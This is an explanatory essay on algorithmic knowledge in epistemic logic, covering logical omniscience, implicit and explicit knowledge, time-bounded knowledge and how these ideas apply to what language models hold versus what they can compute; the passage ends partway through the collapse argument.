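# Algorithmic knowledge and AI systems: what a model knows, what it can compute, and how to test the difference

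## What is the difference between holding information and being able to use it?

Algorithmic knowledge defines what an agent knows by what the agent can work out. A person, program or machine knows a fact only if it has a procedure that answers "Yes" when asked about that fact. Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed this definition in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994) as a change to the standard model in epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies knowledge and belief. In the standard model, anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Real agents don't know everything that follows from what they know, and neither do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model can hold information and still fail to give it, or to draw a conclusion from it, when a user asks.

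*An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge* (Soysal 2023) gives an example of such a failure. Ola knows that her school has 6,299 students. She uses the number to order the right amount of school gear, and she answers correctly when people ask how many students there are. But she can't answer when asked whether the number is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself). It is prime, which anyone can confirm by dividing it by each of the 22 primes up to 79 and finding a remainder every time. Larger primes need no checking, because 80 times 80 is more than 6,299.

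According to Soysal, Ola lacks a way of getting from the number of students to the answer. She is not missing any fact about the school, so counting the students again or checking the enrolment records would not help her. Perhaps she cannot test whether a number is prime and does not remember the answer, or perhaps the test would take her too long.

Ola can also know something she has to calculate, as a second case from Soysal suggests. Ola has never thought about the number 19,822, but if someone asks her for 19,822 + 2, she says 19,824 at once, using a pattern she relies on whenever she works out a tip. Most people would say that she already knew the answer, although it takes her a short calculation. Soysal follows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that knowing whether something is so is a capacity to make one's actions depend on whether it is so. Ola has that capacity for the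 headcount and the sum, but not for primality. Stalnaker grants that there is no natural line between information within easy reach and information that is not, and says that where to draw it depends on the context.

Someone may also be able to use information for one purpose but not another. Stalnaker describes a "shrewd but inarticulate" chess player who can use information to choose a move but not to answer a question. An experienced baseball outfielder runs to where the ball will land but could not say where or when it will land. So "able to use it" always means able to use it for some purpose, and answering questions is only one such purpose.

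### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

The standard model of knowledge cannot represent Ola's predicament. It goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) and uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. In this model, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every possible world consistent with the agent's information.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who wants to feed the hens only if there is no dog in the yard. She cannot see the yard, but she has sharp hearing. The hen never stops clucking, and the dog never barks. Two facts (hen or no hen, dog or no dog) make four possible worlds. Suppose there is a hen and no dog. The clucking rules out the two worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds contain a hen, so Zoe knows that there is a hen. Only one contains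 a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog. Logicians write K*p* for "the agent knows *p*" and define it as true in a world *w* if and only if *p* is true in every world that the agent cannot tell apart from *w*.

For Zoe this gives sensible results. For Ola it does not:

1. Ola knows that her school has 6,299 students. By the definition, the school has 6,299 students in every world that her information leaves open.
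2. The number 6,299 is prime as a matter of arithmetic, so there is no possible world in which a school has exactly 6,299 students and the number of its students is not prime.
3. Therefore the number of students is prime in every world that her information leaves open.
4. By the definition, Ola knows that the number is prime.

The same reasoning applies if we replace primality with any other consequence of what she knows. An agent in this model knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. It also knows every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in all worlds. This result is called logical omniscience.

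Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give two principles that together imply that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. The first says that an agent who knows *p*, and knows that *p* implies *q*, also knows *q*. The second says that an agent knows every valid statement, meaning every statement true in every world of every possible-worlds model. If *q* follows from *p*, then "*p* implies *q*" is valid, so the agent knows it by the second principle. An agent who knows *p* therefore knows *q* by the first. Both principles hold whatever one assumes about which worlds the agent can tell apart, so adjusting Zoe's hearing or Ola's records won't remove the problem. It comes from defining knowledge as truth across possible worlds.

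Hintikka saw this difficulty early in the book, where he called it "clearly inadmissible" to infer that people know *q* merely because they know *p* and *q* follows from it, since they may not see the connection. His first remedy was to change the vocabulary. If *q* follows from what someone knows, then *q* is "defensible" for that person and the denial of *q* is "indefensible", whether or not the person has noticed. Critics, including Roderick Chisholm, disliked the reproach implied by "indefensible". Ola is unsure about 6,299 only because there are limits to what she can work out, so she has done nothing wrong.

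A remedy that lasted longer keeps the mathematics but changes what K stands for. K now describes implicit knowledge, which is whatever is true in every situation compatible with the agent's total state, whether or not the agent can work it out. Explicit knowledge is what the agent can use. Ola explicitly knows that there are 6,299 students, so she implicitly knows that the number of students is prime.

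This removes the absurdity from the standard model but leaves explicit knowledge undefined, and an account with no logical constraints would allow too much. Some logicians include "impossible" worlds, in which contradictions can be true, among the worlds an agent has not ruled out. In the most permissive version, a person can believe "*p* and *q*" while believing neither *p* nor *q*. Soysal grants that a very odd person might be like that. The objection is that the model doesn't constrain what ordinary people believe either. It allows Ola to know how to add 2 and yet not know 19,822 + 2, a sum she gives at once. An acceptable definition has to require more than this but less than omniscience, and the algorithmic proposal is an attempt to find one by looking at the procedure the agent uses.

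### When the idealisation does no harm

Implicit knowledge is enough for much of computer science. Engineers who design networks often reason in terms of what a component "knows". Halpern and Moses (1990) quote a typical example in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*: once the sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows that the current data packet has arrived, so it can safely discard the packet and send the next one.

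The sender in this example may be a few lines of code, and it does no reasoning. It is correct to say that the sender knows its packet has arrived because, in every possible run of a properly designed system, a sender that holds an acknowledgement is one whose packet has arrived. The designer works this out in advance and writes a rule that depends only on the acknowledgement. Suppose the sender's state also implies some unrelated theorem of arithmetic. Under the standard model, the sender knows that theorem too, which sounds ridiculous but does no harm, since no rule in the system depends on it and nobody will ask the sender about it. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that, as long as the designer ascribes the knowledge from outside, the agents don't have to compute what they know or answer questions about it.

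Implicit knowledge is not enough when an agent has to find the answer for itself. Halpern and colleagues argue that an agent can base its actions only on what it explicitly knows, and that explicit knowledge requires a suitable algorithm and the resources to run it. In their blackjack example, an expert and a novice at the same table may have exactly the same information, and therefore the same implicit knowledge, but they use very different algorithms to draw conclusions from it. A model that records only implicit knowledge does not capture this difference.

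The idealisation does more damage in security, where Halpern and Pucella point to adversaries who cannot factor a large number. Some encryption schemes publish the product of two secret primes. The product determines the primes, just as 6,299 determines the answer to Ola's question, so in the standard model every eavesdropper already knows the secret and the scheme protects nothing. In practice, the difficulty of finding the factors protects the secret, and the standard model leaves that difficulty out. The problem is milder in game theory, where a prediction that players will settle on an equilibrium means little if they cannot compute it.

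Whether implicit knowledge is the right notion to use depends on who has to do the computing, so the answer can differ for the same system. An engineer who asks what the contents of a database imply can use implicit knowledge and spend a week working out the implications, but a customer who types in a query gets whatever the query procedure returns.

### What a language model holds and what it can produce

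A language model is like that database, except that nobody can simply read off its contents. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that change during training but not during ordinary use. The prompt is the text a user supplies. In one forward pass, the network turns the tokens so far into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and ends with a probability for each possible next token. These lists are the model's internal states. To produce text, the software picks a next token according to the probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text and runs another forward pass.

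Each forward pass allows only a limited amount of computation, and a model that must answer in its next token gets only one pass. If the model first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, each extra token adds another pass, and the steps already written become input for later passes. Developers can also change the model's weights. After the initial training on a vast body of text, they usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions.

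If such a model is asked Ola's question and the prompt states that the school has 6,299 students, the answer is fixed, as it is for Ola. Whether the model gives that answer may depend on whether training left a record that 6,299 is prime, whether one forward pass is enough to work it out, or whether the model gets the chance to write out the divisions. If the headcount was in the training text but is not in the prompt, the model must first recall the number, and it may fail to.

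Some recent work on language models makes a similar distinction. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025) informally defines a model's implicit knowledge as the answers that an algorithm could compute from the model's probabilities. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) defines explicit knowledge as the questions and tasks that a model, with a fixed computation budget, solves with sufficiently high probability by generating text. According to the 2025 paper, a chatbot's explicit knowledge is always contained in its implicit knowledge and is generally much smaller. For example, a model's weights determine which ten-token continuation of a prompt has the highest probability. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10<sup>50</sup> candidates, and sampling a few of them is not a reliable way to find the most probable one.

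"Implicit knowledge" in this sense is not the same as K. Whatever an agent implicitly knows in the logicians' sense is true, whereas a model trained on mistaken text may assign high probabilities to mistakes. The informal definition, taken literally, is also too broad. An algorithm can compute that 6,299 is prime from a model's probabilities, but only because it can compute this without them. By that standard, even the crudest language model implicitly knows all the arithmetic that any algorithm can settle, which is logical omniscience again in a slightly weaker form. The definition of explicit knowledge avoids this problem because it sets a budget and requires the model itself to generate the answer. Chains of thought are still hard to classify. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* allows that their results could count as implicit or explicit knowledge, depending on how one looks at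 them.

The word "explicit" can also describe the form in which a network stores what it has learned. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) holds that neural networks have no explicit knowledge because they contain no explicit rules. It suggests attributing to them instead what the philosopher Martin Davies called tacit knowledge, and looking for it in the model's internals. A network could lack explicit knowledge in this sense and still answer every question correctly.

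The 1994 definition comes from work on processors, knowledge bases and card players. Applying it to a language model requires decisions that the earlier work did not, such as how many tokens the model may write before its answer counts. Can we define the difference between what a language model holds and what it can use precisely enough to classify a given fact for a given model? And what observation would reveal that difference, when a wrong answer can look the same whether the model never had the fact, had it but did not recall it, or recalled it but drew no conclusion from it?

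## How does algorithmic knowledge define knowing?

Halpern and colleagues built their 1994 definition on a model of systems with several agents, which Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) set out at length in the textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge*. At any moment, each agent has a local state, which holds all the information the agent has. Ola's local state might contain the number of students at her school and little else. The environment's state holds relevant facts that no agent's state records, such as how many students are off sick today. The environment's state and the agents' local states together make up the global state.

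A run is one complete history of the system, with a global state for each time 0, 1, 2 and so on. The system itself is the set of all runs that could happen. A point (*r*, *m*) picks out time *m* in run *r*, and points do the work that possible worlds did for Zoe and her hens. Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if the agent's local state is the same at both. The definition of implicit knowledge is then:

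> K*p* holds at a point if and only if *p* is true at every point that the agent cannot distinguish from it.

As long as the headcounts in Ola's state are accurate in every run, she still implicitly knows that the number of students is prime. The model does not yet represent what she can work out.

### Putting the algorithm in the agent's state

To take account of it, Halpern and colleagues split the local state into a pair (A, ℓ). A is the agent's knowledge algorithm (they call it the local algorithm) and ℓ is the agent's local data, meaning the rest of the local state. The algorithm takes a statement and the local data as input. It always halts, and it returns "Yes", "No" or "?". Algorithmic knowledge is then:

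> X*p* holds at a point if and only if A(*p*, ℓ) = "Yes", where A and ℓ are the agent's algorithm and data at that point.

Ola's algorithm answers "Yes" to "the school has 6,299 students" and "?" to "the number of students is prime". Suppose a teacher shows her how to test whether a number is prime by dividing it by small primes. She has learned nothing new about the school, but her state now contains a different algorithm, which answers "Yes" to both statements. The definition allows this because an agent may use different algorithms at different points and may construct a new one from information it receives.

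Halpern and colleagues conclude that part of having an algorithm is knowing when to use it, so their model's state includes A, the one algorithm that the agent applies at that point. A simpler definition would leave A out and say that an agent knows something if it could run some algorithm that gives the right answer. Under that definition, Ola would have an algorithm for every question, even when she can't tell which algorithm to use. She can run one that always says "Yes" and another that always says "No", and one of the two must be right about whether she implicitly knows a given statement.

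The split also separates "knowing how", which belongs to the algorithm, from "knowing that", which belongs to the data. Halpern and colleagues point out that there is often more than one way to make the split. A secret key, for instance, could be treated as data or as part of the decryption procedure, and the modeller has to choose. Anyone who applies the definition to a language model's weights faces the same choice.

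The answer "No" means that the agent does not know the statement to be true, which is different from knowing it to be false. If you haven't seen how a coin landed, the right answer to both "the coin shows heads" and "the coin shows tails" is "No". The answer "?" means that the algorithm could not work out whether the agent knows the statement to be true. Halpern and Pucella at one point describe "No" as the answer of an agent who can compute that the statement is false, but their formal condition for a correct "No" requires only that the statement is false in at least one of the worlds the agent considers possible.

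### Sound and complete algorithms

Nothing in the definition of X stops the algorithm from answering "Yes" to falsehoods. If it says "Yes" to everything, the agent has algorithmic knowledge of everything, contradictions included. Halpern and colleagues accept that X, as it stands, is a notion of belief. They think this is reasonable, because real agents make mistakes, and a knowledge base that gives a wrong answer may correct it when more information comes in. To get knowledge, they add a condition. An algorithm A is sound for an agent in a system if, at every point where the agent uses A and for every statement *p*:

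- if A answers "Yes", then K*p* holds;
- if A answers "No", then K*p* does not hold.

If an agent's algorithm is sound, X*p* implies K*p* by the first clause. K*p* implies that *p* is true, because every point is indistinguishable from itself. So an agent with a sound algorithm can algorithmically know only truths.

A single correct answer doesn't establish soundness, because the condition covers every point at which the agent uses the algorithm. Suppose Ola never learned to test for primes and says "Yes" whenever someone asks whether the number of students is prime. She is right this year, but if the system includes a run in which the school has 6,300 students and she gives the same answer, her algorithm is unsound, and this year's answer expresses a belief that happens to be true.

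Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because an algorithm that always answers "?" is sound. An algorithm is complete if it always answers "Yes" or "No", so completeness alone is also easy, because an algorithm can say "Yes" to everything. Suppose an algorithm is both sound and complete. If K*p* holds, it must answer "Yes" or "No" because it is complete, and it cannot answer "No" because it is sound, so it answers "Yes" and X*p* holds. Since X*p* also implies K*p*, algorithmic and implicit knowledge coincide, and the agent is logically omniscient again. Pucella (2004), in *Reasoning about Resource-Bounded Knowledge*, remarks that algorithms with both properties are hard to come by, and inefficient when they do exist.

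Most applications need definite answers to only a few questions. Halpern and colleagues therefore define completeness relative to a set of statements Φ and a set of local data L. An algorithm is complete in this sense if it answers "Yes" or "No" to every statement in Φ whenever the agent's data are in L. Once Ola has learned to divide by small primes, her algorithm might be complete for the statement "the number of students is prime" and all headcounts below 10,000, even though she would give up on a thirty-digit number. They link soundness to an agent's rationality, because a rational agent does not want to act on incorrect information, and completeness to expertise, because an expert answers "?" less often.

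A network component may need even less than this. The sender in the earlier example stops transmitting a packet once it knows that the packet has arrived. Suppose it receives a message that a third machine could have sent only after the packet arrived. The sender's state now implies that the packet has arrived, so K holds. But its program checks only for an acknowledgement, so X does not hold and the sender transmits the packet again. This wastes a little bandwidth but does no other harm. Halpern and colleagues conclude that engineers who say a component "knows" something often have in mind the outcome of a particular test, which is algorithmic knowledge.

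Soundness also limits how an algorithm can handle negative statements. Pucella considers algorithms that treat "No" as it works in ordinary speech, so that answering "No" to *p* means answering "Yes" to "not *p*", and vice versa. Suppose such an algorithm is sound and its user hasn't seen the coin. It cannot answer "Yes" to "the coin shows heads". It cannot answer "No" either, because it would then have to answer "Yes" to "the coin does not show heads", which the user doesn't know, so it has to answer "?". An algorithm of this kind therefore cannot be both sound and complete unless the agent has full information about every statement.

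### What agents know about their own knowledge

Two laws hold for every knowledge algorithm, sound or not:

- if X*p* holds, then KX*p* holds;
- if X*p* does not hold, then K(not X*p*) holds.

An agent always implicitly knows whether it has algorithmic knowledge of a statement. The algorithm's answer depends only on the algorithm, the statement and the local data. The algorithm and the data are both part of the agent's local state, which is the same at all the points the agent cannot tell apart, so the algorithm gives the same answer at all of them.

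Pucella derives the second law from the first, using the standard laws for K. Suppose X*p* is false. The agent cannot implicitly know something false, so KX*p* is also false. An agent in this model implicitly knows what it does not implicitly know, so it implicitly knows that KX*p* is false. The first law implies that X*p* is false whenever KX*p* is false. The agent implicitly knows every law of the system, including this one, so it implicitly knows that X*p* is false.

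In both laws the outer operator is K. They imply that Ola, before her lesson, implicitly knows that she has no algorithmic knowledge of whether the number is prime, but not that she can tell anyone so. To have algorithmic knowledge of her own algorithmic knowledge, she would need an algorithm that answers "Yes" to X*p*. This is a different input from *p*, and the definition does not constrain how the two answers relate, so an algorithm may answer "Yes" to *p* and "?" to X*p*.

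### Encryption, blackjack and a fast database

Public-key encryption is a clear case of two agents having the same implicit knowledge but different algorithmic knowledge. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published function, but decrypting it takes either a secret key or an enormous amount of computing. If the intended recipient and an eavesdropper both have the encrypted version of the word "sell", they both implicitly know the message, but only the recipient, who has the key, can work it out without an enormous amount of computing.

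| | Recipient | Eavesdropper |
|---|---|---|
| Has the encrypted message | Yes | Yes |
| Has the secret key | Yes | No |
| Knowledge algorithm | Decrypts the message with the key | Has no efficient way to decrypt |
| Implicitly knows that the message is "sell" (K) | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithm's answer to "the message is 'sell'" | "Yes" | "?" |
| Algorithmically knows that the message is "sell" (X) | Yes | No |

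The eavesdropper has implicit knowledge of the message because the encrypted text determines it, but Halpern and colleagues observe that this knowledge would probably be of no practical use. They add that the recipient, who relies on the code, has a good idea of the eavesdropper's data, namely the encrypted text without the key, and is mainly uncertain about the eavesdropper's algorithm, which might be able to break the code. The model can represent this uncertainty because agents' states include their algorithms, so the eavesdropper can have a better algorithm at some points than at others.

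Blackjack players can differ in both their data and their algorithms. A novice's data are typically the cards in hand and the exposed cards on the table, and the novice uses a simple rule to decide whether to draw another. A card counter also remembers the cards from earlier rounds and uses them in a more sophisticated way. The odds favour a sufficiently skilled counter over the house, but not the novice. Halpern and colleagues extend the example to financial traders, who can gain an advantage from better information or better methods of estimating future prices.

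The third example is a knowledge base that gives up some answers for speed. Its data are a formula that sums up everything its users have told it. Ideally, it would answer "Yes" to a query exactly when the query follows logically from that formula. Deciding whether a query follows is co-NP-complete, so probably no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a weaker logic of explicit belief. For formulas in a certain standard form, a program can check in polynomial time whether believing one formula implies believing another in this logic. Whenever this implication holds, the second formula also follows from the first in ordinary logic.

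Halpern and colleagues turn Levesque's logic into a knowledge algorithm. The algorithm answers "Yes" if the query passes the fast test and "?" otherwise. It can't answer "No" after a failed test, because the query may still follow in ordinary logic. The algorithm is therefore sound and fast but incomplete. In *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) make the related argument that we can't determine what knowledge a set of written facts provides until we specify what reasoning we expect from the machine that uses them.

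### Earlier proposals and the logic of awareness

Other researchers had already tied knowledge or belief to what an agent can derive. In Kurt Konolige's 1986 model, an agent has a base set of statements and a set of inference rules, and it believes the statements it can deduce from them. Halpern and colleagues represented this model in their 1994 framework by putting the base set in the agent's local data and letting the rules determine the algorithm. This works if the base set is finite and some procedure can always settle whether a statement is deducible. Konolige also allowed systems without such a procedure, which fall outside the 1994 framework because its algorithms must halt. *Knowledge and the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Parikh, 1987) introduced linguistic knowledge, which according to Pucella is essentially algorithmic knowledge with sound algorithms.

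In 1988 Yoram Moses proposed a treatment of resource-bounded knowledge. That same year Halpern, Moses and Mark Tuttle extended it to interactive proofs, in which one party convinces another of a claim by exchanging messages. They focused particularly on zero-knowledge proofs, from which the second party gains nothing they could not have computed themselves, apart from the truth of the claim. Implicit knowledge does not help describe such proofs, because by that standard even telling someone the prime factors of a large number gives them no new knowledge. According to *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge* (Halpern, Pass and Raman, 2009), Halpern, Moses and Tuttle's paper defined interactive proofs using a notion called practical knowledge. It left open whether some formula about knowledge is true exactly when a proof is zero-knowledge, and Halpern, Pass and Raman found such a formula.

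Algorithmic knowledge is most closely related to the logic of awareness, which Ronald Fagin and Halpern published in 1988. In that logic, an agent has a set of statements it is aware of, and it explicitly knows *p* if it implicitly knows *p* and is aware of *p*. The set can contain any statements, so the logic does not explain how an agent comes to be aware of some statements and not others. Algorithmic knowledge offers one explanation, because we can count an agent as aware of *p* if its algorithm answers "Yes" or "No" when given *p*. If the algorithm is sound, X*p* then holds exactly when K*p* holds and the agent is aware of *p*, which is the 1988 definition of explicit knowledge.

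Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*, object that implicit knowledge and awareness together are not always enough for explicit knowledge. In their example, an exam asks two students whether an angle in a diagram is 30 degrees. Both have learned the three facts about triangles that the proof uses, but only one has all three in mind. The other has momentarily forgotten that an exterior angle equals the sum of the two remote interior angles, and gets stuck halfway. Both implicitly know that the angle is 30 degrees, because it follows from what they have learned, and both are aware of the statement, because it is in the question. By the 1988 definition, both therefore explicitly know the answer. Kubono and Tojo change the definition so that a gap in awareness can also make worlds indistinguishable, so the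 second student cannot rule out worlds where the angle has another size.

This objection is convincing if being aware of a statement means having it in mind. It does not affect the algorithmic version, under which the second student would not count as aware of the statement because her procedure would return "?" for the angle.

### Choosing between four approaches to omniscience

Halpern and Pucella compare algorithmic knowledge with awareness, impossible worlds and a syntactic approach, which lists the statements that an agent knows. All four are equally expressive in one respect. For any finite list of statements, however incoherent, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly those statements. For algorithmic knowledge, an algorithm that answers "Yes" to those statements and no others is enough.

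The awareness version of this result requires an agent that considers no worlds possible. Every statement, even a contradiction, is then true in all the worlds the agent considers possible, because there are none. The agent therefore implicitly knows everything, and the awareness set picks out the statements on the list. If the agent must consider at least one world possible, it cannot know both *p* and "not *p*" in an awareness model, because no possible world makes both true. The impossible-worlds approach has a similar limit if at least one of the worlds the agent considers must be genuinely possible. Neither restriction affects the syntactic approach or algorithmic knowledge, because they use a list or an algorithm to define what the agent knows, without reference to worlds.

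The difference matters once probabilities are added, because there must be at least one world to assign probability to. In an awareness model, logically equivalent statements always have the same probability, even if the agent doesn't know they are equivalent. In an impossible-worlds model, their probabilities can differ, and the probabilities of *p* and "not *p*" need not add up to 1. Halpern and Pucella therefore think impossible worlds are better suited to describing the subjective probabilities of an agent with limited reasoning ability.

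When expressive power does not settle the choice, they suggest asking why the agent falls short of omniscience. Someone weighing the outcomes of a military attack may never have thought of one of them, and awareness describes this well. If the agent lacks computing power, algorithmic knowledge is a natural choice, provided the modeller has a particular algorithm in mind. But if Alice wants to estimate the chance that an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message, and neither knows nor cares which algorithm Eve uses, a model with awareness or a simple list will serve her better.

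Halpern and Pucella's remaining case closely resembles Ola's. Alice does not know whether a certain large number is prime. She seems to consider two worlds possible, one in which it is prime and one in which it is not, although one of them is impossible. Halpern and Pucella favour impossible worlds here. They object that under algorithmic knowledge we would have to read "Alice knows that the number is prime" as "Alice knows that it is prime as tested by a particular algorithm". This objection is fair if we want to describe how the situation looks to Alice, but weaker if we want to know whether a given procedure computes the answer from the number, because that question already refers to a particular algorithm. Using impossible worlds is also difficult because the modeller has to decide which ones to include. Halpern and Pucella suggest beginning with a world for every combination of answers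 (2<sup>*k*</sup> worlds for *k* numbers) and removing worlds as the agent's calculations rule them out.

### Where the laws of algorithmic knowledge come from

If an agent can have algorithmic knowledge of any list of statements, there can be no general law that someone who knows one thing also knows another. For example, an agent may know "*p* and *q*" without knowing *p*. Pucella proves that every formula about K and X that holds in all the models follows from the laws of propositional logic, the standard laws for K, and the law that X*p* implies KX*p*. The 1994 definition is therefore as permissive as the most permissive version of impossible worlds, and it too allows Ola to know how to add 2 without knowing 19,822 + 2.

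The definition becomes informative when we specify how the algorithm behaves. For example, if an algorithm answers "Yes" to "*p* and *q*" exactly when it answers "Yes" to *p* and to *q*, then an agent that uses it knows "*p* and *q*" exactly when the agent knows both parts. Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* develops this idea for agents that reason by fixed rules. X*p* holds if *p* follows from the agent's observations by those rules. So if a rule derives *u* from *s* and *t*, then X*s* and X*t* together imply X*u*.

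Pucella's main example is a standard description of an eavesdropper's abilities, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in 1983. It uses rules like these:

- If you receive a message, you have it.
- If you have two messages joined together, you have each of them.
- If you have an encrypted message and the key that decrypts it, you have the message inside.

Suppose Eve has intercepted a message encrypted with one key, and also its decryption key, which the sender has encrypted with a second key. In Pucella's model, she has the message because it is inside something she received, and she knows implicitly that she has it. But she cannot extract it using the rules, so she does not know algorithmically that she has it. If she then intercepts the key that undoes the second encryption, the third rule gives her the first decryption key, and applying the rule again gives her the message. She then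 knows algorithmically that she has it.

Agents of this kind can also acquire some algorithmic knowledge of their own algorithmic knowledge. Pucella adds a rule that lets an agent derive from any statement *t* that it algorithmically knows *t*, so X*t* implies XX*t*. No equally simple rule exists for recognising ignorance, because a derivation stays valid however many observations the agent adds. If Eve could derive "I do not algorithmically know that I have the message" before she intercepted the last key, she could still derive it afterwards, when it would be false.

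Similarly, the laws that come from the rules can be used to prove that Eve can derive something, but not that she can't. The designer of a secure protocol wants to show that she can't, which requires checking the rules themselves to confirm that no derivation exists. A program can do this in polynomial time for the Dolev–Yao rules.

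## How does the definition handle limited time and wrong answers?

The 1994 definition requires the knowledge algorithm to halt but sets no limit on how long it may run. Suppose Ola would need three weeks of long division to find that a large number is prime. Her algorithm eventually answers "Yes" when asked whether the number is prime, so by the definition she has algorithmic knowledge of the answer even before she starts dividing.

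Halpern and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two meanings of "time". Time in a run is measured in rounds, whereas complexity theory measures time by the number of instructions a machine carries out. The modeller chooses what a round is, for example a period long enough for every machine in a network to send a message to every other. In the model, the algorithm always delivers its answer within one round, however many instructions that takes. The modeller therefore has to choose rounds long enough to make that assumption realistic, and spread any longer computation over successive states. Suppose Ola does one division per round and her data record the results so far. Her algorithm then only has to check whether the list of results is complete, and she comes to know that 6,299 is prime in the round when she finishes the last of the 22 divisions.

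This gives sensible results, but the time limit is still a choice about the model, and the logic can't express it. We can't use K and X alone to say that Ola could work out an answer in a minute but not in a second.

### Knowledge within a time limit

Duc, in *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*, includes the time limit in the formula. K<sup>*n*</sup>*p* means that the agent, if asked about *p*, can reliably answer "yes" within *n* units of time. This is a form of algorithmic knowledge, although K without a number stands for implicit knowledge. K<sup>0</sup>*p* describes what the agent can use at once. A chess player with a minute left for her next move can also use whatever she can work out in that minute, which is K<sup>60</sup> if the unit is a second. If K<sup>*n*</sup>*p* holds for some *n*, however large, the agent can work out *p* eventually.

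The word "reliably" excludes luck. *Why explicit knowledge is not enough*, a part of Duc's doctoral thesis, gives the example of a shooter who once hits a target a kilometre away by accident. The shot was possible, but the shooter lacks the ability to make it. Similarly, an agent may answer quickly because it happens to try the right algorithm first, but K<sup>*n*</sup>*p* requires that it can pick a suitable procedure for the question. The procedure can be a proof, but Duc also allows sensing the environment, looking something up or asking an expert.

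Duc's basic logic has three laws about such knowledge:

- If the agent can work out *p* within some time, it can also do so within any longer time.
- If the agent can eventually work out *p*, and can eventually work out that *p* implies *q*, then it can eventually work out *q*.
- The agent can eventually work out every theorem of the logic.

The second and third laws resemble the two principles that produced logical omniscience, with "eventually" added. They combine in the same way, so if "*p* implies *q*" is a theorem, an agent that can eventually work out *p* can eventually work out *q*. Nothing similar holds for K<sup>0</sup>, because the logic allows an agent to have *p* and "*p* implies *q*" immediately available but not *q*, or even to have nothing immediately available. So Duc's agents are omniscient only about what they could work out with unlimited time.

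To replace "eventually" with a number, Duc turns to complexity theory. Suppose an agent has stored some facts and wants to know whether *p* follows from them in propositional logic. It can go through every combination of truth values for the simple statements involved and check that *p* is true whenever all the facts are. Twenty simple statements have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion. An agent that checks a million combinations per second would finish the first task in about a second and the second in nearly 13 days. (Duc's own formula puts only the length of the query in the exponent, which gives too low a figure when the stored facts contain simple statements that the query does not.)

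One agent can make such an estimate about another without solving the problem itself. In encryption, the sender instead needs a lower bound on the time an eavesdropper would take. An eavesdropper who has the encrypted word "sell" can eventually work out the message, and the sender wants to be sure that this will take longer than the message needs to stay secret.

Duc's third law suits an agent that can fall back on a general theorem prover. It assumes that knowing something means being able to prove it, which Soysal considers far too strong an assumption for people. Someone may know a theorem because a mathematician told them and they remember it, without knowing how to prove it. Duc's broad reading of "procedure" would cover this case, but his laws still require the agent to reach every theorem somehow.

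### A single threshold

Duc's notation creates a separate kind of knowledge for every number *n*, whereas people ordinarily speak of knowing something without mentioning a time. Soysal keeps a single kind of knowledge by fixing a threshold, written ε, of perhaps a few seconds:

> An agent knows *p* if and only if its algorithm answers "Yes" to *p* within time ε, and *p* is true.

Without the requirement that *p* is true, this defines belief. Ola knows that 38,624 is not prime because she immediately sees that it is even. If she would need three weeks to decide about 38,629, she doesn't yet know whether it is prime. The threshold ε depends on the context. In a timed quiz it may be a split second, so a person may not count as knowing something that she would count as knowing in a dinner conversation. For a machine, computation is a more natural measure than seconds, so ε becomes a limit such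 as one forward pass or a hundred tokens.

Truth is a weaker requirement than soundness. The Ola who never learned to test for primes but says "Yes" anyway meets the truth requirement in a year with 6,299 students, since 6,299 is prime, even though her algorithm is unsound. Soysal offers truth only as a minimum and suggests possible additions, such as requiring the algorithm to also be right in nearby worlds where the agent uses it. That addition would disqualify this Ola, because her "Yes" would be wrong if one more student had enrolled.

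Soysal also reintroduces worlds, which the 1994 definition of X omits. A world, possible or impossible, is open to an agent if everything the agent's algorithm affirms within ε is true in it and nothing the algorithm denies within ε is true in it. So an agent believes *p* exactly when *p* is true in all the worlds open to it. If the algorithm affirms *p* within ε, *p* is true in every open world by definition. The converse holds because there is an impossible world in which exactly the statements affirmed within ε are true. That world is open, so anything true in all open worlds is true there and must be one of those statements.

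The same reasoning applies to knowledge, except that only correct answers count. Until Ola does her divisions, one of the worlds open to her is an impossible one in which the school has 6,299 students and that number is not prime. The divisions rule this world out. Here the algorithm determines which impossible worlds are included, whereas the earlier impossible-worlds approach left that choice to the modeller. Soysal's framework also lets the algorithm output actions as well as answers, to avoid what Soysal sees as an overly linguistic picture of knowledge.

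### The collapse argument

A competent reasoner does not miss obvious consequences of what she knows. This suggests a modest-looking rule: anyone who knows some statements also knows whatever follows from them in one trivial step, such as the step from *p* and *q* to "*p* and *q*". As the philosophers Bjerring and Skipper point out, the rule brings back full logical omniscience:

1. Suppose an agent knows some premises, and a conclusion follows from them by a long proof in which every step is trivial.
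2. By the rule, the agent knows the result of the first step.
3. The second step uses only the premises and that result, so the agent knows its result too.
4. By repeating this to the end of the proof, we find that the agent knows the conclusion.

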